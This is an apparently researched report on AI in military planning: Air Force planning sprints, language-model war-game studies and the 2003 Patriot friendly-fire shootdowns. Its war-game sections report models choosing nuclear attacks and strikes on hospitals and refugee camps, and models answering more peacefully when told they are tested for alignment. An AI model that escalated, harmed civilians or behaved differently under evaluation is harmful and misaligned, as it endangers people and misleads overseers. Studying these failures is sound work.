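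How much safety a human in the loop adds depends heavily on the tool, so a commander who hears only that a person checked the plan has learned little. The same calculation can be applied to plans made by people. If 48 per cent of them are valid, as in DASH-3, about 35 per cent of the plans that pass the same review are invalid. That is worse than the result for the 70 per cent tool, although the two figures come from different tasks.

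The most important number, the half of errors that reviewers are assumed to catch, is invented. The Air Force has not published a measured rate. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones, which suggests that a junior crew might catch fewer than half. The rate could also fall as the tools improve, because an airman who has approved thirty good plans in a row may not look closely at the next one. Automation bias usually develops this way. The formula also counts every invalid plan equally, whether it would waste a missile or hit a village.

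### Linking the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of the decisions into one sequence and called the event MASH, adding "multi" to the front of the old name. One program recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to it, and a third built the courses of action. In each run the three programs came from different teams. Members of the Space Force worked in the crews for the first time. Like the airmen, they looked for faults in the software's reasoning and reported them to the developers.

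The results are mostly statements by the people who took part. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. His account is more relevant to shared decisions than the 97 per cent figure because it describes people using the software, but it is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and it concerns speed. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) reports that Elizabeth Frost, the Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the event, described a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the plans during the second week, but she gave no figures for either. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the earlier successes.

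The organisers showed that programs from rival companies could exchange data without breaking down. This is an engineering achievement, but it also lets mistakes pass from one program to the next. If the first program misjudges what a crew may do about a target, the second can choose a weapon well suited to the wrong action, and the third can build a careful plan around it. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may find nothing wrong with it.

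Another sprint followed in July 2026, this time with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The rules of engagement changed during the fight, which made the test harder and more realistic, because a plan can become unlawful or forbidden after a program writes it but before a crew carries it out. Analysts compared baseline runs with runs in which the crew had the companies' tools, and researchers gathered data on how hard the operators were working, so the organisers could again measure people and software together. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports their conclusions without numbers. Frost said that a well-designed combination of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, which is plausible. It would be useful to know how the operators used those resources, and in particular whether they used them for checking.

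Ohlund wants future sprints to present problems that have no perfect answer. This would make the sprints more like war and their results harder to score. Two experienced officers can usually agree that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud, but they may well disagree about whether to risk a tanker to save a ship.

### When airmen trust the tools

Many participants arrived at DASH-3 sceptical. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said she had doubted whether software could help with anything so difficult and nuanced, but came to trust it as a starting point. She described some of its output as "about 80% solutions", meaning good foundations that still needed work. This is a healthy kind of trust, because someone who expects to finish a plan will probably read it. It is less clear that this attitude would last through a month of plans that arrived in seconds and turned out fine.

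Some people trust such tools too little. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced that it would endanger him. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, argues that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is only useful if people feel it with tools that deserve their trust, and researchers cannot establish that with a questionnaire. They have to watch what people do with the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who had to identify targets in a hypothetical task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The study compares their decisions with those of 702 members of the public. A similar study of how people choose courses of action would be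 harder to design, but it would fill the main gap in the DASH results.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that the service should keep the uses of AI narrow at first, so that operators have a good intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess them. This is a sensible way to keep trust in line with quality, but the tools are most attractive where operators lack that intuition. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH-2, said that he would naturally send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but that the exercise had made him think of using a satellite instead, which would keep the aircraft out of danger. He valued the software for producing options he would not have thought of. He also said that he lacked the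 training to make full use of other services' systems, so he is unlikely to know if the program proposes a satellite that can't see the target at that hour.

The common interface built for MASH looks the same whichever company's program is running behind it. Crews therefore do not have to learn several layouts, and the Air Force can replace a weak tool with a better one. But an airman who has learned to rely on a program that is right 97% of the time might one day be reading the output of a program that is right 70% of the time, on an identical screen. A label with the tool's name and its record on the kind of problem at hand would be easy to add.

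### Who would answer for a bad plan

Air Force officers consistently say that a person will make the final decision, but they use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" in their own way. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps to create the options, while with a human on the loop the computer recommends, prioritises and sequences, and the person just makes some final decisions. By the usual definition, both arrangements are in the loop. His distinction is still useful because it describes a change from writing plans to approving them. An airman who only approves plans may gradually lose the skill of writing them, and much of the ability to spot a bad one.

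The person who approves an attack may also not work with the program directly. Ohlund pointed out that a battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or on a computer network, and prepares options for a general who does. He wants computers to prepare those options so that the right commander gets the best possible set. The general would then be responsible for the decision while seeing perhaps three of 300 options, after a program had ranked them and a battle manager had narrowed them down.

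Suppose that the infrared weapon from DASH-2 had gone into a real plan, missed its target in the cloud and killed people in a nearby house. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), Finney said that some tools gave inaccurate answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. Claude put the responsibility mainly on the developers, who have to make sure that their algorithm includes the right factors, and he added that two weeks had not given them time for proper checks. The Air Force and the developers could each have prevented the deaths, and so could the battle manager, by looking at the forecast. How much blame he deserves would depend on whether anyone had told him that the program didn't account for the weather, and on how many other plans were waiting for his approval.

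## Language models as strategy advisers in war games

The DASH tools worked on set problems, with tables of weapons and some agreement about what made a plan valid, whereas a general language model will attempt almost any problem an officer can put into words. Its makers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. An officer can ask it how to take a bridge or whether to fire on a hostile fleet, and will usually get a fluent reply. The advice may be feasible but still not what the commander wants, because following it would lose too many soldiers or widen a war the commander is trying to contain.

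American commands are already trying out language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the contracts, including Thunderforge, a pilot programme that uses the models to draft plans and war-game them for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

### Turning a language model into a planner

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early example from the US Army Research Laboratory, used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 Turbo without training a new model. Everything the model needed was in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The prompt gave the model the role of commander's assistant and included short extracts from doctrine on, for example, flank attacks and mobile defence. It described the map as a river with four bridges and listed every friendly and enemy unit by type and position. The mission was to cross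 the river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side.

The model returned a plan in a fixed format, with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. A command could order a unit to move to a point on the map, fighting any enemies it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The system then drew the plan on a map. A person could type a correction, and the model would revise the plan within seconds.

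The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. For each version of the system, they generated five plans and ran each one ten times. They used the same two corrections throughout. The first was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was for the scout to go alone to one bridge and for most of the other units to split into two groups and go after the enemy's artillery. With these corrections, the scores rose and varied less, and the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average. It also lost more of its own units than the expert. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because the model gave its orders only once, at the start, while the expert could change his throughout. The enemy defended fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so the researchers did not test the plans against an opponent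 who adapted.

This was a very simple shared decision, and some of the improvement came from the person's tactical ideas. The result shows that the model could carry out two specific instructions. The paper presents this as alignment with the commander's intent, but intent matters most where there are no instructions. The mission text did not specify what losses the commander would accept, and the scoring gave ten points for destroying an enemy unit and took ten away for losing a friendly one, though few commanders would value the two equally. A more informative test would give the model two intents, one to cross by dawn almost regardless of losses and the other to preserve the force for the next battle, and check whether the plans differed in the right way.

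Turning a battlefield into text also causes problems. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, examined Donovan, a planning system built on language models, and found that it lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Such a system may describe a flank attack well but misjudge whether the tanks can get there in time, a mistake that a staff officer with a map can catch.

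### How models handled a president's priorities

One study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did vary what the person in charge wanted. The researchers divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where many Chinese militia boats confronted a US carrier group. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game.

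The president had three priorities, in order: to protect the lives of American service members, to limit damage to the carrier group and to avoid escalating the crisis. The researchers ran the models with and without these priorities. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese vessels more often, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. Shooting first might protect American lives, but avoiding escalation was also a priority, and a president who wrote these instructions might be appalled to find that they had made an attack more likely. The human teams always had the priorities, so the study can't show how much these changed the experts' advice.

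Across the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. By this count, the oldest model was the closest to the experts, but it was also the most likely of the three to fire at the Chinese vessels. The count treats every action as equally important, so a model can score well by matching the experts on sanctions and intelligence even if it differs from them on whether to start shooting. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to choose holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect.

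The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. A staff that used one of these models to play a cautious enemy general, and then a reckless one, might have seen both make the same choices.

### Games in which nobody could refuse

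Most of the other studies have no human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

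Rivera and colleagues scored each action by its severity, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up around 0.2 per cent of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. It once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers present these results as a proof of concept, not a forecast.

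*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The available actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

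The rules probably explain some of this, because the side that had escalated further gained territory each turn. They don't explain the differences between models or the effect of a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war.

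Drinkall studied the choice of targets, which is closer than escalation to what a tactical staff decides. He ran 90 simulations of an air war with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Six countries each took up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, and the possible targets included a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. Attacking such places violates the legal principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilian objects from military ones. Llama struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs and averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per run. GPT-4o struck one in about a third of its runs and averaged 1.5 per run, and Gemini struck one in about a sixth and averaged 0.9.

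Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The estimates are rough because each is based on three past attacks, but the increase appears in all three models.

Half of the 30 actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no people played the game for comparison. If all six countries picked actions at random and used all their moves, one action in six would hit a civilian target, or 42 per run. Even Llama therefore mostly avoided civilians. A commander wouldn't find this very reassuring, because no deliberate attack on a refugee camp is acceptable. But it does suggest that the models had learned the rule against attacking civilians and applied it unreliably.

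### What one more sentence can change

Three studies from August and September 2026 test newer models, and each varies the question slightly to see whether the answer changes.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average answer was about 21. When he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, every model became less willing and the average fell to 7.

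The factors behind the answers also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A commander who cares about both winning and sparing civilians would want to know which weights produced the advice.

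*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 8 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A commander who asked only once would not know that a second answer might differ. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, but the benchmark cannot show whether this reflects prejudice or a fair reading of North Korea's position.

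The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised an invented country that could destroy a rival without any risk of retaliation. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so the strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it recommended a strike in 93 per cent of runs with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese. Five of the other models recommended a strike in most runs, whatever the language.

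### From the game to the war

None of these percentages can be applied to a real headquarters, because the games leave out most of what a real adviser would know, and their rules and menus affect the results. The models also change quickly. Rivera and Lamparth tested models that are now years out of date, so the finding that GPT-3.5 was quick to shoot is only of historical interest. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested shortly.

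The lack of real stakes is harder to assess, because it may bias the results in either direction. Touchent presented his scenario as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. This suggests that games make models look more violent than they would be in a real conflict. But Chupilkin's models became more peaceful when they were told of a test, so a model that recognises a game as a test may look safer than it is. Rivera's team avoided the issue by not telling the models that they were in a simulation. Human experts in war games have no real stakes either, so Lamparth's comparison is at least fair on this point.

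The instability of the advice does carry over from war games to a real headquarters. From 2024 to 2026, researchers using different models, games and measures kept finding that models disagree with one another and that small changes in the question can change the advice. A headquarters would have this problem even if its model gave much less violent advice than the ones in the games, because its officers will word their questions differently from one night to the next.

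Users may also benefit from the same sensitivity. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that simple interventions by the user can curb escalation by models, and that not all escalation is undesirable. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games because it showed restraint while its opponents took its territory, and few commanders would want an adviser that did this. A good adviser escalates when the commander's purpose calls for it. But adjusting the prompt until the advice seems right works only if someone already knows what the model should recommend.

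The largest difference between these games and current military practice is that no one in the games could reject a model's decision. When a model in Rivera's simulation chose a nuclear attack, the simulation carried it out. In a headquarters with a human in the loop, the same output would be a recommendation, and the harm would depend on what the officers did with it.

### When a staff only wants options

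A defender of language models could accept all these results and still want a military staff to use one. Tired officers tend to repeat what they did last time, which makes them predictable. A model that gives five different answers to the same question can't be relied on for the right one, but it might be quite a good source of ideas. If four answers are useless and the fifth is a crossing point nobody had considered, the staff has gained a new option for a few minutes' reading.

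This is a good argument, and it works best where officers can recognise a bad idea on sight. Any competent officer will strike out an attack on a hospital. Officers will find it much harder to notice that a plan allows slightly too many casualties in return for speed, because the trade-off is spread across dozens of small choices about routes and timing. The plan will look sound, and it may be sound for a commander who weighs casualties against speed differently.

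The model may also leave out a whole kind of option. Since Payne's models never made a concession, a list from one of them might well omit withdrawal. A staff can reduce this risk by drafting a few options before seeing the model's, and by asking for the missing kind directly, as in "give us the best plan for pulling back". The simulated discussions in Lamparth's study are a reason not to have the model criticise its own list, at least with models of that generation.

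### Officers who have used a model's advice

There is much less evidence about real officers. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, planners have used language models to war-game courses of action, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the experiment as a model for the rest of the Army. Another Small Wars Journal article (2026) reports that in a November 2025 exercise, the software increased novice planners' output and helped them apply doctrine more deeply. These gains are useful for a school, but a plan can follow doctrine closely and still miss what the commander wanted.

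War on the Rocks describes a planning team in which some members kept working with an AI tool and seemed to get better answers. They may have learned to ask better questions by persisting, or the better planners may have been the ones who persisted. The two explanations are hard to separate because the members chose for themselves whether to continue.

Controlled experiments have so far dealt mainly with how far people trust such advice. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the West Point study, found that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Their task had a right answer, unlike the choice of a plan. The researchers also want to see whether sergeants and older officers behave the same way. A study quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found that people tended to reject an algorithm's recommendations, above all when many civilians might be hurt.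 Explaining the recommendations reduced this reluctance and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully. Rejecting a recommendation can be the more dangerous error if the recommendation was to hold fire.

It therefore remains largely unknown whether officers choose better courses of action with a model's help, as it was after the DASH sprints. Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon and helped to build the nuclear benchmark, wants every major war game that uses AI to compare staffs with and without the tools. It concedes that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning, though it would have good reason to announce such proof if it had any. The comparison should also include a commander who writes down his priorities beforehand and then judges the finished plans without knowing which staff had the model.

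### Who chose the priorities

A commander who approved a strike on a refugee camp because a model had listed it would deserve the blame, since he needed no technical knowledge to refuse. Blame is less clear if a unit loses forty more soldiers than necessary because a staff officer left the commander's limit on losses out of the prompt. The commander had a duty to check the model's plan, but he approved a balance of risks that he had not set and probably could not see. The officer who wrote the prompt and whoever bought the model had each made part of his decision for him. Drinkall similarly argues that choosing between models with such different records during procurement means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

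An investigator would need the exact prompt and model version to work out what went wrong. Chupilkin notes that companies can change their models without notice, so the same question asked a month later may produce different advice that doesn't repeat the original mistake.

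## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The rules of the war games gave nobody the power to stop a model's choice, but the American soldiers who ran Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 could overrule their machines. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In less than two weeks that spring, it destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Investigators later reconstructed both losses, so the evidence shows how a crew can lose control of a fast machine, but not how often this happens.

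A Patriot battery's radar tracks flying objects. Its computer classifies each one, partly by how it flies, and shows it as a symbol on a screen. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two operators, an officer who identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant who fires. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the system can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human only on the loop.

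Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He was told that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of hitting the wrong thing was much lower. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of the engagement.

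### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the second of a pair of British Tornados was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at a little under 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They challenged the object electronically and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

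The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile because the Tornado, descending towards its base, met the programmed criteria. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The electronic challenge should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Military jets carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that replies to coded signals. The Tornado's did not reply to the encrypted code, most likely because its power supply had failed without setting off a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery could not try it because nobody had loaded the codes. It might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power. The airmen had a procedure for flying with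 a broken transponder, but they did not know theirs was broken.

The battery's communications equipment had also not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

A well-informed officer might also have doubted the symbol because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that no Iraqi aircraft were flying. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training used generic threats and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

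According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile themselves, which would put them in the loop. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic". The distinction made little difference for the Tornado, because a crew that had learned to trust the symbol would probably have approved the shot if the system required approval, and let it go ahead if the system fired automatically.

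### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot. The new procedure also made the ready switch more dangerous, because a launcher switched to ready would fire at any target the software already had.

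On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries of the same type can make the same mistake, just as one planning program in the DASH sprints could overlook the weather in every plan it wrote.

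Accounts of the order to fire differ. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. He writes that the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

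Hawley also believes that radar interference created a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, searched for a missile and found White's jet. On this account, the software did not mistake the jet for a missile. Six years earlier, in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he had written that the software misclassified the F/A-18. In both accounts, the operators believed there was a missile when there was none. The Defense Science Board said that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents, and it may be impossible to settle the cause of this one.

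White radioed that he could see the missiles and that they were tracking him. Navy officials told his father that it was probably over within four seconds.

### Why the crews could not use their veto

The soldiers formally had plenty of control, since they could hold fire, keep the launchers on standby or abort a missile in flight. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, an incomplete picture of the sky and little practice in questioning the symbol on their display. Longer deliberation alone might not have saved White because, in Hawley's account, the tactical director misjudged what his own order would do.

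Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at this kind of work. An operator who has watched a system perform correctly for weeks pays less attention, and needs time to understand a strange event before responding to it. Hawley argues that such operators often need more training than those who run a system by hand, because they have to understand the machine well enough to know when it is wrong. But after 1991 the Army shortened the training and gave the job to less experienced crews, and its board of inquiry later criticised the training for drilling routines at the expense of critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

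The Army had warnings before the shootdowns. CBS News reports that Patriot had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and that in one of them it would have shot down four F-16s if its missiles had been real. Hawley had described the danger in a 1992 working paper. One of the Army's investigators read it after the war and told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley says, however, that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make but is very weak at predicting when and how often they will make them.

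Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. This fixed the specific problem that Hawley thinks the tactical director ran into, but it would not have saved the Tornado if the crew chose to fire, as the inquiry describes. The Army also began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

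Navies have the same problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and blamed, among other things, rushed training and failed equipment. The ship had a large combat centre and was operating alongside the carrier that launched the jets, so more people and better sensors evidently do not guarantee that the person deciding will know what is in the sky.

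### What happened to the people involved

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said the loss of the F/A-18 warranted no disciplinary action either. But Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, for failing to terminate the engagement after the missile was launched. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. White's father, an Air Force veteran who had flown in Vietnam, told reporters, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

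*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what might have happened to the director. The title refers to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure he or she had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

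One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the regulators who let maintenance lapse.

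Her description requires that the operators had limited control and took an unfair share of the blame. Patriot clearly meets the first condition but mostly doesn't meet the second. After the Tornado was lost, Army commanders first suggested that the cause might be a computer "glitch". Central Command's announcement emphasised the aircraft's broken transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of which concerned how the Army had programmed and deployed Patriot and trained its crews, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

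The proposed reprimand comes much closer. The tactical director would have taken formal blame for missing a chance that lasted seconds, under a launcher procedure at most ten days old. The same Army board criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology", so its members knew that the fault was much wider. The director had a duty to know what his order would do, and some blame would be fair if someone had properly explained the new procedure to him. It is harder to justify proposing to reprimand only him.

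Little of the blame for the system's failures fell on the crews, or on anyone else. Hawley's team traced the crews' failings to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. These people could be identified, and some had seen the test results, so the case gives little support to the idea of a responsibility gap. Central Command could have asked who had cleared the system for war with those results on file, but its public summaries do not suggest that it did.

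### How much trust would have been right

Patriot deserved a lot of trust against its intended targets, so it is too simple to say that the crews should have trusted it less. The Defense Science Board reported that nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, and that the batteries engaged all nine. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage or casualties.

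There were some 41,000 coalition flights, however, and only those nine missiles. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. It would classify 99.98 per cent of the flights correctly and still produce about nine false alarms, as many as the real missiles. When a crew saw the missile symbol, the odds that it marked a real missile would be no better than even. The actual rate of false alarms is not public, but an Army report quoted by CBS News found false missile tracks at various Patriot sites across the region. The computers usually corrected these by themselves.

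A crew might be right to fire even if it knew that most of its alarms were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real missile would kill ten soldiers if the crew held fire, while a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. If the interceptor always hits, holding fire leads to 10*p* deaths on average and firing leads to 2(1 − *p*), so firing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in six.

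The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have waited. A few more seconds might have allowed the software to correct itself, and would have added little risk if there was still time to intercept a real missile. Training that rewards early engagement discourages crews from waiting. An officer with a minute to decide would probably benefit most from knowing how long it is safe to wait before firing. This depends on the threat, and the Army can teach it in advance.

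Too little trust is also dangerous, and the coalition took that risk after White's death. The Air Force barred Patriot from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The coalition had feared chemical warheads, and one that reached a crowded base could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which is a sounder response if they can exercise it in time.

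### Experiments on trust

The inquiries cannot show whether the crews trusted the symbol because it came from a machine or would have believed a human lookout just as readily. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving some people advice from a program and others the same kind of advice from a person.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the program's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and the way the researchers described the program also affected the answers.

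The people in the middle of that curve look uncomfortably like a Patriot crew trained in a short course. Teaching soldiers what a system can do, without showing them where it fails, could make them trust it more without improving their judgment. The study doesn't prove this, because the researchers did not assign people their knowledge of AI at random, and those who know more about it may differ in other ways. Many more people have used AI since then, so the public of 2026 is probably spread differently along the curve.

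The closest later evidence on military personnel is the West Point study. Its cadets resisted automation bias better than the public, but they had not spent months working with a system that was nearly always right. The experiment discussed on Schneier on Security found the opposite tendency, a reluctance to follow an algorithm. Volunteers in such a study can safely reject the advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. Officers who approve a list of recommended targets face a different situation, since hesitating rarely puts their own lives at risk.

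The Army's exercises before the war came closer to the conditions in Iraq because they put real soldiers at the controls, with real aircraft overhead. They had no comparison group, so their results cannot separate the effects of automation bias from those of bad software or poor displays. They did reveal particular mistakes, which are what crews most need to know about. Hawley wants soldiers to build trust gradually and separately for each situation by working through hard cases. A crew that had practised with friendly jets descending towards their base could have doubted the symbol for an anti-radiation missile and still fired promptly at a ballistic missile.

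## Drone groups in Ukraine that adjust their own attack

In some Ukrainian drone attacks, the last human order may come minutes before the bombs fall, and the drones coordinate the rest of the attack. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had someone at the console who could in principle still abort the missile after launch. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on one such drone attack. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the report's opening, in which three drones flew to a Russian position at night and "decided among themselves exactly when to strike".

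### What an officer described

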